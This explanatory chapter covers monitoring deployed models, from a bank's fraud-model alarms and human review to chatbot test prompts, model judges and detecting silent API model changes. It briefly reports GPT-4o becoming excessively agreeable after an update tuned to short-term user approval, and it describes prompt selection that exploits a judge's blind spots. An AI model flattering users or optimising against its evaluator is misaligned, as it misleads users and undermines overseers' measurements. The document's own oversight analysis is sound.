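A problem with the fraud model can reach a person by two routes. A single doubtful payment goes to an analyst, who has a few minutes to settle it for one customer. An alarm about the whole system, such as one triggered by twice the usual number of flags in a week, goes to the team that runs the model. That team may need days to find the cause, and its fix may affect every customer.

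The two routes need different rules, but evidence from one is useful for the other. Analysts normally release 80 of the 200 payments flagged each day. If they start releasing 140, the total should trigger an alarm, even if each release looks like a routine correction.

### Escalating a single decision

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $100, blocking a genuine payment costs $40 in lost business, and a phone call to the cardholder costs $5 and always reveals the truth. If p is the calibrated probability of fraud, allowing the payment costs 100p on average and blocking it costs 40(1 − p). Without a call, the bank would choose the cheaper of the two. The call is therefore worth making when

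min(100p, 40(1 − p)) > 5

which is true for any p between 5% and 87.5%. Below that range the bank should simply allow the payment, and above it the bank should block it. The range depends on the amount at stake. For a fraud that would cost $2,000, the lower limit falls to 0.25%.

This rule sends people the cases where the model is unsure, so it misses the cases where the model is confidently wrong. If thieves have learned to make purchases that the model scores at 1%, no analyst will see them. The bank should also escalate payments that fail a data check, payments unlike anything in the baseline, decisions that customers dispute, and a small random sample of the rest.

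How much work the rule creates depends on how well the system's uncertainty matches its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

### When is an alarm worth investigating?

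The same reasoning applies to an alarm about the system. Suppose a fault costs the bank $1,000 a day and would otherwise come to light 20 days later, so finding it now avoids a loss of $20,000. An investigation costs $500 in staff time. If p is now the probability of a real fault, the bank should investigate when

p × $20,000 > $500

or when p is above 2.5%. This assumes that an investigation always finds the fault. If it finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 5%.

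To find p, the bank has to know how common faults are. Suppose they occur on 1% of days, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days. In 10,000 days:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. Normal days far outnumber faulty ones, so they produce most of the alarms even though only 5% of normal days trigger one.

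These alarms are still well worth investigating. When the probability of a fault is 15%, an investigation costs $500 and avoids an average loss of about $3,100. It would pay for itself even if a fault cost only $3,250 in total. On a day without an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.1%, and an investigation would avoid an average loss of only about $21.

Now suppose the bank runs 100 such monitors, and a fault still occurs on 1% of days but affects only one of them. Each monitor then has a real fault to find on 0.01% of days. The share of alarms that are real drops to 0.18%, so investigating an alarm avoids a loss of only $36 on average. Together, the monitors raise about five false alarms a day, which would cost $2,500 to investigate. Staff who ignore them are making a sensible decision, so the bank has to improve the alarms rather than tell staff to be more vigilant.

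### Graded alarms and persistence rules

Each possible action has its own cost and therefore its own threshold. If each of these would avoid the same $20,000 loss, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the automatic data checks | $5 | 0.025% |
| Have an engineer investigate | $500 | 2.5% |
| Replace the model with a simple rule for now | $10,000 | 50% |

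A graded alarm starts an automatic check or adds a line to a weekly report when the evidence is weak, calls an engineer when it is stronger, and takes the model out of service only when it is very strong. The thresholds should be lower where the harm is irreversible.

Under a persistence rule, a deviation goes to a person only if it lasts. In the example, an alarm is 18 times as likely on a faulty day as on a normal one (90% / 5%). If a second alarm follows the next day, and chance errors on the two days are independent, the probability of a fault rises from 15% to 77%. Waiting for the second alarm costs about $150 on average, because of the 15% chance of losing another $1,000, but saves about $400 by avoiding most needless investigations. If the fault cost $5,000 a day, waiting would cost about $770, so the bank should act on the first alarm.

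Chance errors are often not independent, though. A long holiday weekend can set off the same false alarm three days running.

Hospitals use similar rules for monitoring patients. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, notes that waiting for a deviation to persist filters out brief ones but may still leave many technical alarms. Some wards had nurses review trends at set times instead of using alarms. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of children in intensive care, tested a "refractory period" of 12 or 24 hours after each alert, during which the software could not raise another for the same child. A bank that copied this should still let a more severe alarm through, because a second fault may begin while the first is being investigated.

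### Grouping alarms and working within capacity

One fault can set off many alarms. If payment amounts mistakenly arrive in cents, the monitors for amounts, scores and flags may all raise alerts within the hour, and the team should receive one message instead of a dozen. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that did this for a large online gaming platform, where more than ten thousand rules were generating about 300,000 alerts a day. Filtering cut these to about 15,000. A second step classified each minute's remaining alerts by whether an engineer needed to act, with a reported accuracy of 98%. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the step works, because a system that never called an engineer would also score 98% if engineers needed to act in only 2% of minutes.

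Fixing a bad alarm rule is better than continuing to filter its output. The platform's engineers adopted nearly 100 of over 300 proposed rule changes, which removed more than 50,000 false alerts a day.

Even when alarms are good, there can be more of them than people have time to review. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking alerts by risk and having analysts work down the list until their time runs out. An alert ranks higher if, for instance, several different detection rules go off on the same machine within a short time, or if alerts of its type are rare. Across eight datasets, a real alert outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranking used only the rule's severity level. Most of the data came from test networks, and the attack in the one real company network was simulated,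 so the ranking may do worse against attackers who try to avoid it.

The bank should rank single payments by the loss a review would avoid, not by their fraud scores. A $20 payment with a 70% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $14, while a $2,000 payment with a 10% chance has an expected loss of $200.

The bank also needs some spare capacity. If a team can review 200 flagged payments a day and an average of 200 arrive, a backlog will build up because the team can't save unused time from quiet days for busy ones. If a fault doubles the flags to 400, the reviewers will fall further behind just when the model most needs checking. The bank should decide beforehand what happens to payments that nobody has time to review.

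### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many useless alarms start to dismiss them unread. Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors and nurses about prescriptions. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can override more than 90% of such alerts, and the habit can extend to correct alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busy wards may differ in other ways.

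Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, examined 66,634 alerts advising doctors at a New York health system to reduce certain diabetes treatments for patients aged 75 or older. In a randomised trial, a set of prompts that included these alerts had no significant effect on prescribing. The study's abstract reports that the odds of a doctor acting on an alert were 32% lower when several appeared at once. But fatigue was only part of the problem, because fewer alerts would not have persuaded doctors who thought the advice was wrong. Among the few comments that doctors left, 308 disagreed with the medical guideline and 203 objected that the alert didn't fit their work, for example because another doctor was responsible for the drug.

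A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified response to a duplicate or a known exception. It recommends also tracking response times, the reasons for overrides, and what happened to patients afterwards.

Teams that monitor AI models have the same trouble. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) attributes this to statistical tests that people set up without knowledge of the business, and adds that the reasons for a threshold are often recorded only in chat messages or personal notes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that repeated alarms with no clear use can lead teams to ignore monitors or switch them off. It would help to count how many of each rule's alarms turn out to be real. If 15% of a rule's alarms should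 be real, the chance of 20 false alarms in a row is only 3.9%. After such a run, someone should revise or retire the rule.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who does look at a case may simply agree with the machine. Researchers call excessive trust in automated advice automation bias.

An explanation shown beside an AI's decision can make reviewers less likely to catch an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 mistakes but abandoning 23 right answers. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources seemed irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 if a source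 seemed to support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

AI advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they reversed their judgement to match the AI 67 times, and 38 of those reversals were from right to wrong. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

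*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real product may make fewer errors, but a long run of good advice could build even more trust.

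Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered correct ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on six invented cases, while those offered advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from not having good advice on those three cases rather than from following bad advice.

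The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. If an analyst can approve a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the bank will get too many approvals.

Reviewers also miss unfairness. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants often put the company's interests ahead of fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the system. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly notice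 that women are being refused more often, so comparing refusal rates between groups is a better check.

Case-specific warnings seem to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is also machine advice, so it would be useful only where the rating models don't make the same mistakes as the model giving the advice.

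### Does human review improve decisions?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in randomised medical trials, where physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

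Human review can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. Reviewers fix 60 of its 100 errors and wrongly overturn 30 correct decisions, which raises the total to 930. If a better model gets 990 right and reviewers fix and introduce errors at the same rates, they fix 6 of its 10 errors but wrongly overturn 33 correct decisions, which lowers the total from 990 to 963. As a model improves, its reviewers have to become more selective or they start to reduce accuracy.

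People can also become less attentive as the machine improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given higher-quality AI.

Review is more promising when the person contributes something the model doesn't have. The bank's analyst, for example, can phone the cardholder. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, cites a finding that some judges, but not all, outperform the algorithm's recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is an association across studies, and other differences between the experiments may explain it.

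Most of this evidence comes from test cases, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. It also concerns single decisions, so it is of little use for judging how well engineers investigate alarms. A bank can measure its own reviewers because its snapshots hold both the model's decision and the override. It can send a random share of eligible cases to review, leave the rest to the model, and compare the outcomes. If it also asks reviewers for their own answer before they see the model's, it can measure how often they then change a correct answer.

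### Finding the cause

Suppose the bank's flags double from 200 to 400 a day, and an engineer has to find out why. It makes sense to start with the causes that are quickest to check and leave those that require true outcomes until last. The early checks also make the later ones more reliable, because faulty data can look exactly like a change in customers.

| Possible cause | Check | Usual response |
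|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Count rows and empty fields, and compare units with the schema | Repair the source and use a fallback rule meanwhile |
| Pipeline fault | Run the training code on stored raw inputs and compare the features | Repair the code or undo its release |
| New model version or setting | Run the same snapshots through the old version | Roll back |
| Population change | Compare flag and error rates within groups | Set a new threshold or recalibrate; retrain if the model lacks experience with the new group |
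| Changed relation | Compare recent outcomes with the model's scores | Retrain on new outcomes, with a fallback rule or suspension until then |

A deviation may have two causes at once, so after repairing a data fault, the engineer should check that flags return to about 200. If they fall only to 300, something else is wrong.

Once outcomes are available, the bank can split a rise in errors into the part from a different mix of payments and the part from a changed relation. Suppose small and large payments used to be equally common, and the model got 0.9% of the small ones and 1.3% of the large ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 1.1%. Large payments now make up 70% of payments, and the model gets 2.0% of them wrong. Its error rate on small payments is unchanged, so the overall error rate is 0.3 × 0.9% + 0.7 × 2.0% = 1.67%.

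With the new mix and the old error rates, it would have been 0.3 × 0.9% + 0.7 × 1.3% = 1.18%. The change in mix therefore explains 0.08 points of the rise, and the other 0.49 points come from worse performance on large payments. Lowering the share of large payments would hardly help. The bank has to find out what has changed about them. (This split is only as good as the groups. A change in mix within the large payments would look like a changed relation.)

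*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to subgroups that nobody has named in advance. Its method, SHIFT, first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. These two limits prevent alarms about trivial changes. The method runs this test separately for changes in inputs and changes in the relation. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the drop. In the bank's case, it might identify payments at petrol stations as the subgroup and then the merchant code as the variable that explains the drop.

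SHIFT keeps a variable on the list of possible explanations unless the data rule it out. With little data it can rule out few variables, so a long list may only reflect a small sample. Singh and colleagues leave the final judgement to an expert. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) also separates population change from a changed relation, using a fixed sequence of checks for credit models.

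Much of this work is still done by hand, as the review by Naveed and colleagues found.

### Choosing a response

A response that doesn't fit the cause can hide the problem. Suppose flags have doubled because amounts arrive in cents. If the bank raised the threshold until the model flagged 200 payments again, the control chart would look normal, but the model would be flagging the wrong payments. A new threshold is appropriate when the model still ranks payments correctly and only the frequency of fraud or the cost of mistakes has changed.

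Rolling back to an earlier model helps if the new version caused the problem, but it doesn't fix a data fault. The old model may also depend on features that the pipeline no longer produces, so the bank should test a rollback before it needs one.

A fallback rule is a simple substitute for the model, such as flagging for review every payment to a new merchant above a certain amount. If this rule caught 50% of frauds with the same number of flags, it would be worse than the healthy model in the earlier example, which caught 80%, but better than the same model after thieves adapted, when it caught 40%. Leest and colleagues add that other teams who use the model's predictions need a warning when a fallback replaces it. For example, another team might use the fraud score to help set credit limits.

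Suspending a model makes sense when the possible harm is severe and nobody yet knows the cause. With a loan model suspended, staff could decide every application by hand for a week. A bank that suspends its card payment model can't stop all payments, so it needs a fallback rule that it has already tested.

Retraining is the right response when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or when customers have moved into a range where the model had few examples. But a retrained model can fail on cases the old one handled correctly. *TRACE* (2026) warns that even if only the inputs have changed, the new model's performance on the original population can change unpredictably. Its example is a hospital model updated for new patients that must not get worse for existing ones. The paper proposes using a score to decide whether a replacement may go live, based on how much the model's predictions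 and the input data have changed. A bank with enough labelled cases can test more directly by running both models on old and recent payments and comparing recall in each important group.

### Why automatic retraining can entrench a fault

Some systems retrain themselves whenever a drift detector raises an alarm, a practice that *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes in security software. This saves time when a diagnosis would have led to retraining anyway, but in other cases it can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one.

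A model retrained on the amounts wrongly recorded in cents learns that 6,420 is an ordinary amount for a tank of fuel. If the system also replaces its baseline with the new data, the alarm stops. When an engineer corrects the unit months later, the model, which was trained on cents, starts making mistakes on the correct data.

Late outcomes also put wrong labels in the retraining data, which is harder to notice. After thieves adapt, the model misses 90 frauds a day. If customers report only a third of these within a week, a model retrained on last week's payments is trained on 60 frauds a day labelled "genuine". It then gives the new kind of fraud lower fraud scores and flags fewer of these payments, so even more of them have the wrong label at the next retraining.

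The bank can still automate the training itself, but it should use only records that have passed the data checks and whose outcomes are complete, or that auditors have labelled. A person should confirm the diagnosis and compare the new model with the old one before release. Complete outcomes take 60 days, which is another reason to have a fallback rule ready.

### Who can stop the system?

The person on call should be able to switch to the fallback rule without asking permission. If a fault costs $1,000 a day, waiting three days for a committee costs $3,000. The bank can limit the risk of a hasty decision by writing down the stopping conditions beforehand, such as data checks failing on more than 20% of payments or recall clearly below 60%. Restarting the model is less urgent, so it can require approval from the model's owner and someone who did not build it.

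This authority has to be available at night and during holidays. It also has to be safe to use, because an employee who gets blamed for every unnecessary stop will wait too long the next time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rightly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. The bank may buy its model from one company and its data from another, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* lists external providers among the many parties who may share responsibility for a failure. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as an open question. Whatever the contract says about repairs, the bank should keep its own means of disconnecting the model, because its customers are the ones affected. Legal duties of human oversight may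 add requirements.

### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the model doesn't help customers already affected by its errors. Suppose amounts arrived in cents from 9:00 on Monday to 15:00 on Wednesday, and the bank scored 22,500 payments in those 54 hours. It can find these payments by the feature-code version in their snapshots, recalculate the features from the raw inputs, and run the model again.

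If this changes 480 decisions, with 450 payments wrongly flagged and 30 wrongly allowed, the bank should release any of the 450 it is still holding and tell the affected customers why their cards failed. It should ask the other 30 cardholders about their payments now, rather than wait for them to notice a strange charge. A lender in the same position would reassess the applicants it had refused and invite those who now qualify to apply again. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the lender may need to consider compensating them.

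Running the corrected model again shows only what it would have decided, which may also be wrong, so customers still need a way to appeal. The bank should add each correction to the record and keep the original decision, since investigators and courts may need to know what happened at the time. It should also mark the 22,500 faulty records so nobody uses them as a baseline or trains the next model on them.

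## How are language models and agents monitored?

Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that answers 10,000 customer questions a day. The bank usually learns later whether a payment scored by its fraud model was fraudulent, but for most of the chatbot's paragraph-long answers, no later outcome shows whether they were right.

### What changes when the output is text

The bank can't grade answers by comparing them with a stored text, because a question usually has many right answers. "You have 60 days to dispute a charge" and "Disputes must reach us within 60 days" share few words but mean much the same. "You have 90 days to dispute a charge" is wrong, though it differs from the first answer by only one number.

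The same prompt can also produce different answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score z for each candidate token and picks one at random, with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. If the only two serious candidates score 2 and 1, the model picks the higher one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. A temperature of zero ought to remove the randomness. But as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain, the scores themselves fluctuate a little, because computers process requests in batches that affect the arithmetic and may send the next request to different hardware. One changed answer is therefore hardly evidence of anything, and the bank has to compare rates. Rao and colleagues give this variability as a reason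 to monitor after release, since tests beforehand may not bring out everything a system does.

Text also has no fixed table of features. The fraud model receives the same columns for every payment, so the bank can chart each one. For the chatbot, the bank first has to decide which numbers to extract from the text.

### What simple measurements can establish

Answer length is the easiest property to monitor. If the average answer drops from 120 words to 70 overnight, the model, the prompt or a length limit has probably changed, because customers' questions rarely change that fast. The shorter answers aren't necessarily worse. The share of answers that break off mid-sentence is a more useful measure, because those answers are nearly always faulty.

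The bank can also count refusals. If the chatbot normally declines 200 questions a day and now declines 300, a control chart will raise an alarm. The extra refusals may be correct, for instance if more people are asking for someone else's balance. The bank identifies refusals with a list of phrases or a small classifier, and either may miss some when a new model words them differently.

Format errors are the only errors that software can confirm immediately. If the chatbot has to fill in a form for another program, a schema check can test every form it produces, although a form that passes may still contain the wrong account number.

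An embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, calculated so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy and the old-versus-new classifier both work on embeddings, so either can detect from the embeddings of customers' questions that they have started asking about the new student card. Embeddings of the answers are a poor guide to correctness, because the 60-day and 90-day answers would have almost the same embedding.

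User feedback adds information from outside the system, but only some customers give it, and they can report only the errors they notice. The Air Canada passenger had no reason to complain about the chatbot's answer until the airline refused the refund. User approval can also be misleading. GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after an update in April 2025, which OpenAI attributed to giving too much weight to short-term user approval.

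Many chatbots search a collection of documents first and then write an answer from what they find. Naveed and colleagues stress that the two stages need separate measurements. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer "90 days", the search may have returned an outdated page, or the model may have misread the right one. The bank can tell which happened only if the snapshot includes the retrieved passages.

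### Fixed test prompts

When any of these measurements changes, the customers or the system may have changed. The bank can check the system separately by sending it the same prompts every night and grading the answers the same way.

Suppose the chatbot passes 180 of 200 test prompts one week and 165 the next. If the two sets of results came from unrelated samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the prompts are the same both weeks, so the bank can check which results changed and get much stronger evidence without running more tests. If 20 went from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

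The overall pass rate can hide a serious failure. If 20 of the prompts concern stolen cards and the chatbot now passes 13 of them instead of 19, the overall rate drops by three points. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes grouping tests by the kind of risk and blocking an update that fails the standard for any group. In exploratory trials on several model versions, targeted tests could uncover declines that overall scores missed.

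Fixed prompts also become outdated. If the bank changes a fee, the answer recorded as correct becomes wrong, and no prompt in the set will cover a product launched last week.

### Model judges on sampled traffic

The bank can check the answers customers received by having a model judge grade a random sample against a written rubric. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) calculated that a strong judge costs about $0.0016 per answer. At that price, grading all 10,000 daily answers would cost about $16, while a person who needed two minutes for each would take 333 hours. The bank can correct the judge's average with a small human-graded sample, as in prediction-powered monitoring, but it still needs to know what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

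*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on four collections of human judgements. The best judge for each collection agreed with people on 90% of cases in one, 86% in another, 74% in a sample of everyday chatbot comparisons and 68% in a set of technical answers. No judge was best on all four, so a bank can't rely on a general ranking to choose one.

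People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can score. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the collection with 86% agreement, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 among people. On the technical answers, the judge reached 0.62, compared with only 0.56 among people. The human grades for those answers are too noisy to show whether a better judge is possible.

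A useless judge can also have high agreement when failures are rare. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, illustrate this with 100 medical notes written by an AI "scribe". If five notes are unsafe and the judge misses all five while wrongly flagging five others, it still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. Its kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If 50 notes were unsafe, a judge with five misses and five false alarms would catch 90% of them.

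In one evaluation of children's health advice that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, when judges were asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, judges were good at noticing added or altered facts but could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

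Judges are also swayed by irrelevant factors, such as the order of the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped two answers, the smallest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time and the better ones did so 12% to 15% of the time. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better. A bank can easily check its own judge by grading a sample twice, once in each order.

Asking the same judge several times improves accuracy only a little, because repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same mistakes. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. If mistakes were independent, three judges that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 90% of the time.

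A judge also loses some of its value as a monitor once the team uses it to improve the chatbot. If the team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest grade, this selection favours answers whose errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when measured by one judge, but by only 13.1 when measured by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend testing such changes on cases that weren't used to select them, with assessors who can't see the judge's scores.

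### Has the chatbot changed, or the judge?

If the average grade falls from 4.2 to 3.9, the chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. The judge is also a model, and its provider can update it. A newer version isn't reliably better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases in two model families, and the larger or newer model was significantly better in only two of them after correction for the number of tests.

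Li separates the two explanations using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few live answers. If the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge has changed. An organisation can check its human reviewers in much the same way, using old, settled cases.

The monitor runs one betting test on the live grades and another on the anchors. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or within a set number of answers after it, and to the chatbot otherwise. The monitor waits because a stricter judge also lowers the live grades, which may set off the quality alarm first.

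Li replayed two real changes of judge, running each 60 times on a dataset of general answers and 60 times on a dataset of summaries. In the first change, a newer Gemini model replaced an older one and graded up to 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading per five answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on general answers and in 50 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, it detected the change in only four runs on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, but this was partly guaranteed, because higher grades can't set off an alarm for falling quality.

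The second change was a harder test because stricter instructions made the judge lower its grades. With a waiting period of 50 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the lower grades to the chatbot in 29 of 120 runs on general answers. Extending the period to 300 reduced this to 10. However, the chatbot had also become worse in half of these runs, and the rule still counted "judge" as the correct verdict. After a "judge" verdict, the bank should therefore regrade recent answers with a judge it trusts before concluding that the chatbot is fine.

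Li also tried what he describes as the industry's default, which is to repeat a significance test on a rolling window after every new observation. On general answers, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, another example of how repeating an ordinary test increases false alarms.

Anchors can't show how the judge handles new kinds of cases. In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed adding regular random audits, in which clinicians grade fresh cases without seeing the judge's verdict. They suggested tracking how often the clinicians and the judge disagree on a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which gives more weight to disagreements over easy cases than over hard ones.

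This example leaves out that adjustment. Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the judge on 10% of notes and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each disagreement adds ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69 to the sum, and each agreement subtracts 0.12, but the sum cannot fall below zero. With an alarm limit of 4 and 20 audits a week, the chart would take about four weeks to detect the rise and would raise a false alarm less than once a year.

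An alarm would not show which side had changed. If the scribe begins to omit instructions about when to seek emergency care, and the rubric doesn't cover them, clinicians will reject more notes while the judge's grades stay the same. The proposal is therefore to review the scribe, the judge, the rubric and the mix of patients after an alarm. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a hospital.

### Changes in a model that someone else runs

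Many organisations use a language model only through a provider's API, the interface through which their software sends requests. The provider may change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the software that runs it. It may also switch to a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The model's name often stays the same after these changes, and *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may then describe a different model from the one customers are using.

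A dated version name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Four of the names were dated snapshots, three from 2024 and one from 2025. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Across 69,600 responses, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. An alarm for every new code would go off constantly, so customers have to test the answers themselves.

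In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. They used several benchmarks and thousands of queries. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a later project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin treat the problem as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy and measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "Your card is blocked" and "Your card is active" match in three of four positions. The researchers also released a million model answers for testing such methods.

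The test often misses small changes to a model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance for a test at the 5% level. Different software running the same model could also produce a false result. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a private copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking each API answer among answers from the private copy. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally likely.

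### Token probabilities and tied answers

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send just the letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They then average the values for each token and compare the averages from two periods. If the averages for two tokens were −0.2 and −1.8 last week and are −0.4 and −1.2 now, the distance is (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4. As with maximum mean discrepancy, shuffling the records shows whether chance could explain that distance.

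The researchers compared methods on 290 altered copies of five small models, with changes as slight as one step of additional training. The score in the table is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is a coin toss:

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
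| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

They then checked 189 live endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) every hour over several months, though most for only part of that time. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider they contacted confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown, though the researchers had set a very strict limit on them. They flagged nothing on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Although the periods differ, this suggests many of the configuration changes behind OpenAI's fingerprints barely affect the answers.

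*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects model changes from output tokens alone. It doesn't require probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned. B3IT looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. Suppose a small update raises one of the tied scores by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two tokens moves from 50/50 to 52.5/47.5, which would take about 3,000 requests to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 99.995/0.005, so the customer sees the same token almost every time.

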